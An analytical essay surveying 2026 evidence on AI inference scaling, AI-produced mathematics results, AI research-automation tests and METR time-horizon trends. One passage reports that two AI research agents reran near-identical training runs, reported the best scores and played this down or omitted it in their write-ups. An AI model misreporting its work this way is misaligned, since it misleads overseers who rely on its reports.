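FrontierMath also shows something closer to a threshold. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets, as the hypothesis predicts. But the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, with five runs on each in each feedback condition. It counted a curve as level if the score rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget over the last doubling, from 5 to 10 million tokens. With 60 runs, a single first success in that range gives a rate of 5.5 points, so one run was enough for a curve to count as still improving. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

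The study then split the progress between generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens each solution takes. The table gives the fitted difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

| Test | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
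|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Security puzzles | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models do better mainly because they reach harder tasks and solve them more reliably. On the security puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, both gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Using a quarter of the tokens on the security puzzles is equivalent to doubling the budget twice. If each doubling adds about five points, this saving accounts for about ten points, far less than the gain from reaching harder tasks.

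However, the split between reach and efficiency depends on the size of the largest budget. Suppose an older model needs 200 million tokens to solve a puzzle and a newer one needs 20 million. With a cap of 50 million, the older model fails, so the study would record a gain in reach even though only efficiency changed.

AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

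### Log-linear returns and a rising ceiling

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published an earlier comparison of old and new models on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports log-linear returns, meaning that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

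According to AISI, larger budgets had rarely changed results before November 2025, because many models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. Herd expected executive function and memory to fix similar weaknesses. But the older models in this comparison also gained substantially from larger budgets, though less than the newer ones, so the change looks like one of degree. The experiment also can't fully separate the models' abilities from the effect of the software that summarised their history.

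Log-linear returns are compatible with newer models having a higher ceiling. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, an older model needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each of ten tasks, needs between 1 and 10 million for each of another ten, and cannot do the rest. A newer model can do 20 tasks in each of those ranges and another 20 that take between 10 and 100 million tokens. The older model scores 10% with 1 million tokens, 20% with 10 million and still 20% with 100 million, while the newer one scores 20%, 40% and 60%. On a logarithmic token axis, each model's score rises in a straight line until it levels off, and the newer model's line is steeper and longer.

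Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the straight line in a similar way. On any one task, success follows an S-shaped curve: the model almost never succeeds below a certain budget, then its success rate rises over a fairly narrow range. The rise comes at different budgets for different tasks, so the curves combine into a smooth line. A single task can therefore have something close to a threshold in tokens, but this is different from a threshold in capacity.

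The token budget a task needs seems to depend heavily on the task's length. AISI found that the smallest number of tokens any agent used to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. It gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, though these rise faster than proportionally. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

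Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that larger token budgets across model generations reflect larger tasks rather than inference scaling. A person also spends more hours on a bigger job, but that doesn't mean their thinking has become more effective. On this view, more capable models mainly extend the range of task sizes over which extra compute helps at a steady rate, before the gains level off.

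The limit of that range may depend on training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two types of model. Some improve with more compute per task only up to the largest amount used in their training, while others keep improving beyond it. He thinks the second type is more recent and that AI companies are still learning to produce it. If he is right, the shift from the first type to the second could plausibly be a change in kind.

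Larger token budgets also make progress look faster. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons on hacking tasks is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget would double about every three months at the larger one. For the best current models, the larger budget raises the time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14. The highest estimates are uncertain. In May 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set took experts 12 hours, and success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a horizon.

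### Repeated attempts

An agent can also spend a large budget on many separate attempts. Suppose each attempt solves the task with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a perfect checker picks out any right answer. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. Suppose also that an attempt succeeds only if five capacities all work, so that *q* is the product of their success probabilities.

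| Each of the five capacities | *q* | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.032% | 3% | 27% | 96% | 2,166 |
| 0.25 | 0.098% | 9% | 62% | 100% | 709 |
| 0.30 | 0.243% | 22% | 91% | 100% | 285 |

Someone who always allowed 1,000 attempts would see success rise from 27% to 91% as each capacity improved by only ten points, and might naturally conclude that the model had crossed a threshold.

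In this model, extra attempts help whenever *q* is above zero, so they don't suddenly become useful at some threshold. When *q* is small, the formula is almost exactly 1 − e^(−*qN*), so the result depends only on *q* multiplied by *N*. Raising each capacity from 0.20 to 0.25 triples *q*, which has the same effect as making three times as many attempts. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve to the left without changing its shape. With every capacity at 0.10, the system would need about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of success, but extra attempts would still help in the same way.

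Real tasks differ in difficulty, which stretches the curve. AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, solved close to 0% of problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, according to a July 2026 METR note on ways to measure agents. If every problem had the same *q*, a system that solved 15% with 1,000 attempts would solve practically all of them with a million, so the actual values must range over many orders of magnitude. The note also cites Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the share of problems solved at least once often grows log-linearly with the number of attempts. Without an automatic checker, choosing answers by vote or with a scoring model stopped improving the result after several hundred attempts.

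In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts help a model that doesn't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o averaged 48% on graduate-level science questions, and answered 74% of them correctly at least once in five attempts. The best reasoning model averaged 78% on single attempts. Some of GPT-4o's gain was probably luck, because the questions were multiple-choice. On a set of logic puzzles with no options to guess from, GPT-4o averaged 13% and solved only 35% at least once in five attempts, while the best reasoning model averaged 96%. Even with up to 50 times as many calls, models that don't reason at length remained well behind reasoning models on some tasks.

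McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that split the same total token budget. With the largest budgets, ten runs solved 61% of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42% for one run. The gain was only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 on TerminalBench. On those three tests, splitting the budget helped only near the very top of the budget range, because a short run usually ended before making much progress. A likely reason, according to Jorgensen and colleagues, is that an agent needs a similar number of tokens each time it solves a particular task, so ten runs that are all too short will all fail.

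On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget into several short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This is partly because a model that solves most tasks in one run has less left to gain. But the results also suggest that newer models get their extra benefit from continuing a line of work, which the formula for independent attempts leaves out.

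### Weak, middling and nearly saturated models

The same amount of extra thinking can help models by very different amounts, even when they all follow the same curve. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds less than one point if *q* is 0.01%, 54 points if *q* is 1%, and about a tenth of a point if *q* is 50%. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes these three regimes for inference-time compute in general: a weak model mostly repeats its failures, a middling one can find right answers with more compute, and a strong one has already solved most of the questions.

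As a model steadily improved, extra thinking would therefore suddenly seem very valuable for a period, and later seem to stop mattering. Someone who saw only the first period might call it a threshold.

The results on The Last Ones fit this account. Of the five models tested, the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off after completing few of the steps, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of them. The three models in between were still improving at the largest budgets.

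Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared two open OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points per extra token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. This pattern would be expected if the smaller model is still too weak to benefit much from extra tokens on the hard test and the larger one has little room left to improve on the easy one, though each curve had only three data points.

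On *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks each combine several mental abilities, raising the thinking setting from low to high helped Claude Opus 4.6 about as much as switching to a clearly better model. If it had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the gain would raise that chance to 72%. Moving GPT-5.4 Pro, which ranks near the top, from high to the highest setting would add less than half a percentage point on such a question. Because these are different steps in the thinking setting, the difference in gains may reflect the amount of thinking as much as the strength of the model.

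Other measurements of progress between generations are less favourable to the hypothesis. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent rise over time in the points models gained per extra token, although the budget at which scores peaked mostly grew. This conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems to, because when returns are log-linear, a curve extending to ten times as many tokens has a lower average gain per token, even if each tenfold increase adds more points.

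*ARISE* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how well they turn extra tokens into right answers. On one mathematics competition, o3 scored 0.30, its predecessor o1 scored 0.13 and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.16. Several models had negative scores, including gpt-oss-120b at −0.33, but a model can score below zero even when its accuracy rises. If the tokens double, each corrected answer adds 0.5 and each spoiled answer subtracts 2, so a model that corrects three answers for every one it spoils still has a negative score. A simpler measure in the same study showed that gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose with more tokens.

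### Trading training for thinking

If extra thinking could always make up for a weaker model, capacity would affect only how much computation a task takes. Ruiloba Portilla used published scores to estimate how much extra thinking makup for less training. To reach 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, and the best trained with a tenth as many used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more thinking for one order of magnitude less training, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

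Training and thinking can substitute for each other only over a limited range. For a given amount of training, scores eventually stop rising however many tokens a model uses, and beyond that point only a better model will help. A graph of the combinations that reach the same score is therefore roughly L-shaped. One arm marks the minimum training needed, however much the model thinks, and the other marks the minimum thinking needed, however much it was trained. The corner matters for the hypothesis because a model with too little training gains nothing from a larger token budget, while a slightly better one may gain a lot.

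These comparisons use the top few models in each range of training compute. Different companies built these models at different times, so better training methods could account for some of the difference. The data are also too sparse to show whether the corner is sharp or rounded.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved from its first right answer onwards, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Their curves could therefore only rise or stay level, and could not show any harm from extra tokens. When the researchers instead scored the no-feedback runs by their last answer, success rates fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

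In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of reasoning in two open models with 32 billion parameters. They added "Wait" when a model was about to stop early and forced an answer when the token budget ran out. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% with 16,000. On science questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. Accuracy peaked at much smaller budgets on easy problems than on hard ones.

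The fall in mathematics is about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues also report that between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens the model changed 79 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 24 wrong ones. That would be a net loss of 55, but the model had only about 33 of the 60 problems right at 12,000 tokens, so the counts can't describe the same 60 problems in the way the study says. The evidence for a decline is weak, but the levelling off is believable and matches what repeated revision does when a model is already near its settling level.

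Another reason longer answers are often less accurate may be that difficulty causes both the length and the errors, as with the distracting documents in *Lost in the Noise*. Balachandran and colleagues noticed that when a model wrote more than it usually did, it was sometimes a sign that the model was struggling.

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) comes closer to showing the hypothesised threshold, through a mathematical analysis of a simplified model. It finds that extra thinking can make the answer worse if the training data doesn't sufficiently cover the skills a task needs. In that setting, extra thinking can go from harmful to helpful as training improves. AISI's published curves can't show whether large models cross such a point on real tasks.

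### What to measure

METR's note describes ways to summarise an agent's score as a function of the tokens, time or money it spends. The usual summary, a score at one fixed budget, is no use for finding a threshold. In the calculation with five capacities, it made a sideways shift in the curve look like a jump from 27% to 91%.

A better method is to compare how many tokens two models need to reach each of several scores. If the newer model's curve of score against log tokens is the older model's curve shifted left, the newer model needs fewer tokens by the same factor at every score. The table gives an invented example.

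| Score | Older model | Newer model, same curve moved left | Newer model, curve of a new shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million tokens | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 10 million | 1 million | 300,000 |
| 30% | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| 40% | never | never | 3 million |

In the third column, the newer model reaches every score at a tenth of the older model's cost, so comparing their costs at each score captures the whole improvement. In the last column, the saving grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100, and then the newer model reaches a score that the older one can't reach at any cost. METR sees some reason to think that new models usually follow the pattern in the last column, and cites McFadyen and colleagues' result on reach. Confirming this would require running the older models far beyond the point where they seem to stop, because a test with a capped budget can't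 show whether a model would never reach a score or just needs a larger budget. Such runs are expensive, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) mentions that some evaluations already use hundreds of millions of tokens.

The shape could change gradually from one model to the next, so even a new shape doesn't prove there is a threshold. Testing for a threshold requires models whose capacities differ only slightly, such as successive versions of one model during training, so that a sudden change in the effect of extra thinking would stand out.

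Each budget would also need separate runs. METR points out that reading a curve off one long run isn't the same as giving an agent several different budgets, because an agent that knows it has a day will work differently from one that knows it has a week. The agent should therefore be told its budget at the start of each run, and only its final answer should count.

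## Mathematics and open-ended research in 2026

Research mathematics is the strongest recent candidate for a threshold effect. In mid-2025, AI models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students (Fortune, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI systems also improved at other kinds of research over those months, but without a comparable jump.

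### From one disproof to 372 problems

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an unreleased model had settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if we place *n* points on a plane. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully scaled grid does slightly better. If we write its number of pairs as *n*¹⁺ᵉ, the extra exponent *e* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement. The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which *e* never falls below a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that this number can be 0.014.

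Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. Algebraic number theorists already knew the tools that show such systems exist, but the link to distances in the plane was unexpected. To find the proof, the model had to recall material from a distant field, recognize that it was relevant, and complete a long argument without a fatal mistake. Failing at any of these would have ruined the attempt, so the product rule seems to describe the task fairly well.

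The model was general-purpose, and no outside software guided it through proof strategies. Herd had expected scripts around a model to combine its capacities, but here most of the combining must have happened inside the model.

After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference-time compute. Repeated runs like these help separate ability from luck. A model with a 1% chance on each of 500 problems will solve about five of them, but it will still have only a 1% chance of solving any one of those five again. Plotting the success rate on one problem against compute is much less useful for finding a threshold in capacity, because success on a single task usually rises over a narrow range of budgets even without such a threshold.

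In July, a Claude model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results that each solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000.

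On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

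*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The recent rate is more than 60 times the average for that earlier period. The previous record for a single year was four.

Counts like this can mislead if they include old solutions that people have only just noticed. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the website that tracks Erdős's problems, but mathematicians had solved some of these years before (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Old solutions are unlikely to explain much of djbinder's count, because few people would overlook a solution to one of the most-discussed problems in mathematics.

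### Steady progress through a cluster of problems

A model can suddenly start solving many more problems even if its ability improves steadily. Suppose its ability rises by ten points every few months, and it solves every problem whose difficulty is at or below its ability. In one field, 100 problems are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 100. In another, 100 problems cluster around a difficulty of 60, with a standard deviation of five.

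| Model's ability | New solutions, difficulties spread evenly | New solutions, difficulties clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 60 | 10 | 48 |
| 70 | 10 | 48 |
| 80 | 10 | 2 |

Ability improves identically in both columns, but an observer of the clustered field would see almost nothing for a long time, then two extraordinary periods, then almost nothing again.

Well-known open problems probably cluster at a difficulty just beyond what mathematicians can solve, because mathematicians have already solved most of the easier ones and tend to work on and write about those slightly out of reach. A model that improves steadily will therefore spend a long time catching up on things people can already do, without solving any open problems. Once it passes the best mathematicians, many problems that have built up over decades come within its reach. The sequence from school competitions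 to a single Erdős problem to hundreds of results fits this account well.

However, open problems probably vary widely in difficulty, since some had gone unsolved for a century and others had received little attention. The same model made progress on only 9% of the problems it tried in October, so most were still out of its reach at the budget it had. If that wave of results came from reaching a cluster of problems of similar difficulty, the model may have reached only the easiest of them, with more results to come.

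### Threshold, effort or easy checking

Three other explanations could account for some or all of the wave:

| Main cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Several capacities crossed a joint threshold | Older models level off on these problems however many tokens they use, while slightly better ones keep improving |
| Steady gains met a cluster of problems | Older models can solve the easier ones, and the pace eventually falls as the cluster runs out |
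| Companies spent more compute and effort | Older models can solve many of the problems with a larger budget, and the pace follows spending |
| Proofs are cheap to check | Fields with equally good checks show similar bursts, and fields without them don't |

The results give some support to the idea that several capacities had to work together. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects comments from mathematicians on the October release. One of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers built on it appeared in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could not have been further apart. A model that has learned the tricks of every field will gain much more from better reasoning than one that has learned only a few.

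But this doesn't require a threshold. Language models have long had an enormous knowledge of the literature, and weak reasoning may have limited their results. If performance is the product of these capacities, it rises in a straight line as reasoning alone improves. The published results come from models that differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell which capacity improved or whether the others mattered.

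A feedback loop between results would be better evidence of a true threshold. The October release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof depends on two other new results from the release. Four papers in the release cite another of its proofs, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. These are small numbers for 722 papers. In Turing's terms, they show that *k*, the average number of useful new ideas to which each idea leads, is above zero, but not that it is near one.

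An account on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten August results, which would be a success rate of 2%. At that rate, trying 4,000 problems would have produced 80 results. The actual number was 372, so by this estimate OpenAI tried eight times as many problems and succeeded almost five times as often. The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on a rumour, the two sets of problems probably differed in difficulty, and OpenAI called the August results a selection, so the true August rate may have been higher.

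More compute per problem doesn't seem to explain the rise from August to October. OpenAI's August figure comes to about $200 per result. For October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all the October attempts together would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is little for a large AI company. The result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more compute.

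Being able to check answers easily could help at three stages. In training, the checks supply a reliable reward. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found an acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, and points out that companies can easily use reinforcement learning in those fields because a program can verify the answers. During the search for a proof, a checker can reject bad attempts. After the search, people can use it to decide which results to believe.

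The proof assistant may have done little during the search. For the August results, the model found the solutions first and then formalised them, rewriting them in a form that a program can check. The share of counterexamples also counts against the idea that the models mainly generated guesses and tested them. Counterexamples are often easy to test, so that method should produce many of them. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release, they made up 21%.

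Checking proofs has become easier, though. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By November, *Transformation* (2026), Quanta Magazine's weekly series on mathematics and AI, was reporting that AI's ability to formalise proofs was changing mathematics. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a proof assistant will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

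Easy checking alone also can't cause a burst. METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public discoveries in several fields up to August. Discovery had accelerated sharply for security vulnerabilities and somewhat in mathematics, but it showed no dramatic acceleration for better optimisations, even though a program can check many optimisations at least as easily as a proof. Perhaps people had already found most of the available improvements, in which case the supply of solvable problems matters as much as the checker. The note predates the October release, so its judgement on mathematics is out of date.

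### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI can invent a useful method rather than prove a stated theorem. Two models had to develop a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Their work was compared with a recent human invention that neither of the two models had seen, in which the model being trained learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

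GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. The improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. If identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5's notes described its reruns as fishing for better results, but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

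This test had an automatic score, just as mathematics has proof assistants. But a proof assistant checks a finished proof reliably and with little compute, whereas a training run takes hours of expensive computing and its score is partly luck. An agent doing this kind of research therefore gets far fewer chances to learn from its failures, and more compute gives it more opportunities to mistake a lucky score for progress.

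Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as judging results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training but still didn't match it. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Giving up on a good method after a few noisy experiments is also a failure of judgement, so problems with execution and judgement are hard to separate.

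Prime Intellect, an AI company, got similar results from research agents that could run experiments and build on the ones that worked. None of the runs, which also had no internet access, produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled existing ones. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Reusing existing tools isn't a weakness by itself, since the unit-distance proof did so too, but the model that produced that proof found an unexpected use for its tools, which these agents generally didn't.

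### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI also tried to automate its own jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

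Mantell and Stewart's verdict on whether AI could take over the work is "not yet". Hong and colleagues report that the Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a model can meet two thirds of the requirements and still fail every task.

If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95%, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time. A model could therefore go from passing almost no such tasks to passing most of them within a few releases, without gaining a new kind of ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found fast progress in abilities that matter for AI research.

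GPT-6 Astra ranked above Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but the two tied on these tasks.

### What poor judgement does to extra thinking

A system that relies on its first attempt loses most of the benefit of a large token budget. Making more attempts helps only if the system can tell which is best. Suppose it writes several independent drafts, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring draft. If quality and scores are both normally distributed, the average gain in quality equals the gain a perfect judge would get multiplied by the correlation between scores and quality. The table shows the gain over a single draft, in standard deviations of quality.

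| Correlation between score and quality | 10 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

A true threshold occurs where the judgement used to choose between drafts has zero correlation with their quality. If the correlation is negative, writing more drafts makes the chosen one worse. The change around that point is gradual, and with weak judgement even 1,000 drafts gain less than ten drafts do with good judgement. Reporting the best of ten identical training runs is an extreme case, because it raises the reported score by 1.5 standard deviations without improving the method.

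To be above the threshold, a model has to be able to tell its better drafts from its worse ones. An overconfident model might still do this, because it could overrate all its drafts equally and rank them correctly. If models are bad at ranking their drafts on open-ended work, that would help explain why the research agents gained so little from their many experiments.

The October proofs show a similar divide. The day after their release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had understood any of them. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. He quotes her as saying that the citations in its proof were often irrelevant and that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. A Lean proof confirms that the theorem is true,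 but no program checks whether the explanation is clear or the references are useful.

The mathematical results also barely tested judgement about what to work on, because people supplied the problems, including the unit-distance problem. Sébastien Bubeck, an AI researcher, told The Washington Post that current models don't understand why they are solving a problem and have no broader agenda. Inventing a training method depends more on this judgement, since much of the effort goes into deciding which question is worth asking.

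### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

The most useful experiment would give the same few hundred problems from the October list to a series of earlier models, with budgets ranging from the original amount to perhaps 1,000 times that. The models would have to predate the release so that they could not have learned the proofs. If they solved many of the problems with larger budgets, effort and steady progress would explain most of the wave. If they levelled off near zero while a slightly later model kept improving, the case for a threshold would be much stronger.

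Researchers could test the clustering explanation more cleanly with theorems that people proved after a model's training data ended. They could choose some that took mathematicians a few days and others that took years, then see how each successive model does at each level. If the clustering explanation is right, success should have moved steadily up this scale throughout 2025 and 2026, even while models solved almost no open problems. If there is a joint threshold, success should jump on this scale too.

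For open-ended research, experimenters could improve only the judging. Epoch's agents could get an accurate score for every method, averaged over many training runs that don't count against their budget. Alternatively, an experienced researcher could choose among an agent's ideas without adding any. If the agents then came close to the human method, judgement was the main bottleneck. Better judging alone would probably not close the whole gap, since the newer models failed to match a method they probably already knew.

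## Capability trends and the forecasts drawn from them

If several capacities reached a joint threshold at about the same time, measures of overall AI ability might bend sharply upwards. Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. But a trend in overall ability also reflects spending, training methods and the choice of measurement scale, so a bend is much weaker evidence of a threshold than an experiment that varies one capacity at a time.

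### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% horizon. METR pays people with about five years' relevant experience to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

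The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times know no more about a project than the AI does, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

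### From seven months to four

In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put the doubling time of the time horizon at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, and its older task set gave 165 days from 2023 onwards. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated about 135 days for the first part of 2025. AISI calculated one doubling time from METR's 80% horizon results since late 2024 and another for its own hacking tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a different set of machine-learning tasks.

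| Tasks and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 6.5 months |
| METR, from 2023 | 5.4 months |
| METR, first part of 2025 | 4.4 months |
| METR, since late 2024 (80% horizon) | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview |
| AISI hacking tasks, since late 2024 (80% horizon) | 4.7 months |
| WeirdML, June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months |

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3 times longer in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eight times longer. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about May 2027 at the faster rate and May 2028 at the slower one.

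In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizon plot with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that the doubling time on the earlier plot was four months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those human times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Horizons also depend heavily on the tasks. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks and 14.5 hours on WeirdML's.

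The tests also no longer measure the newest models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent rate. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

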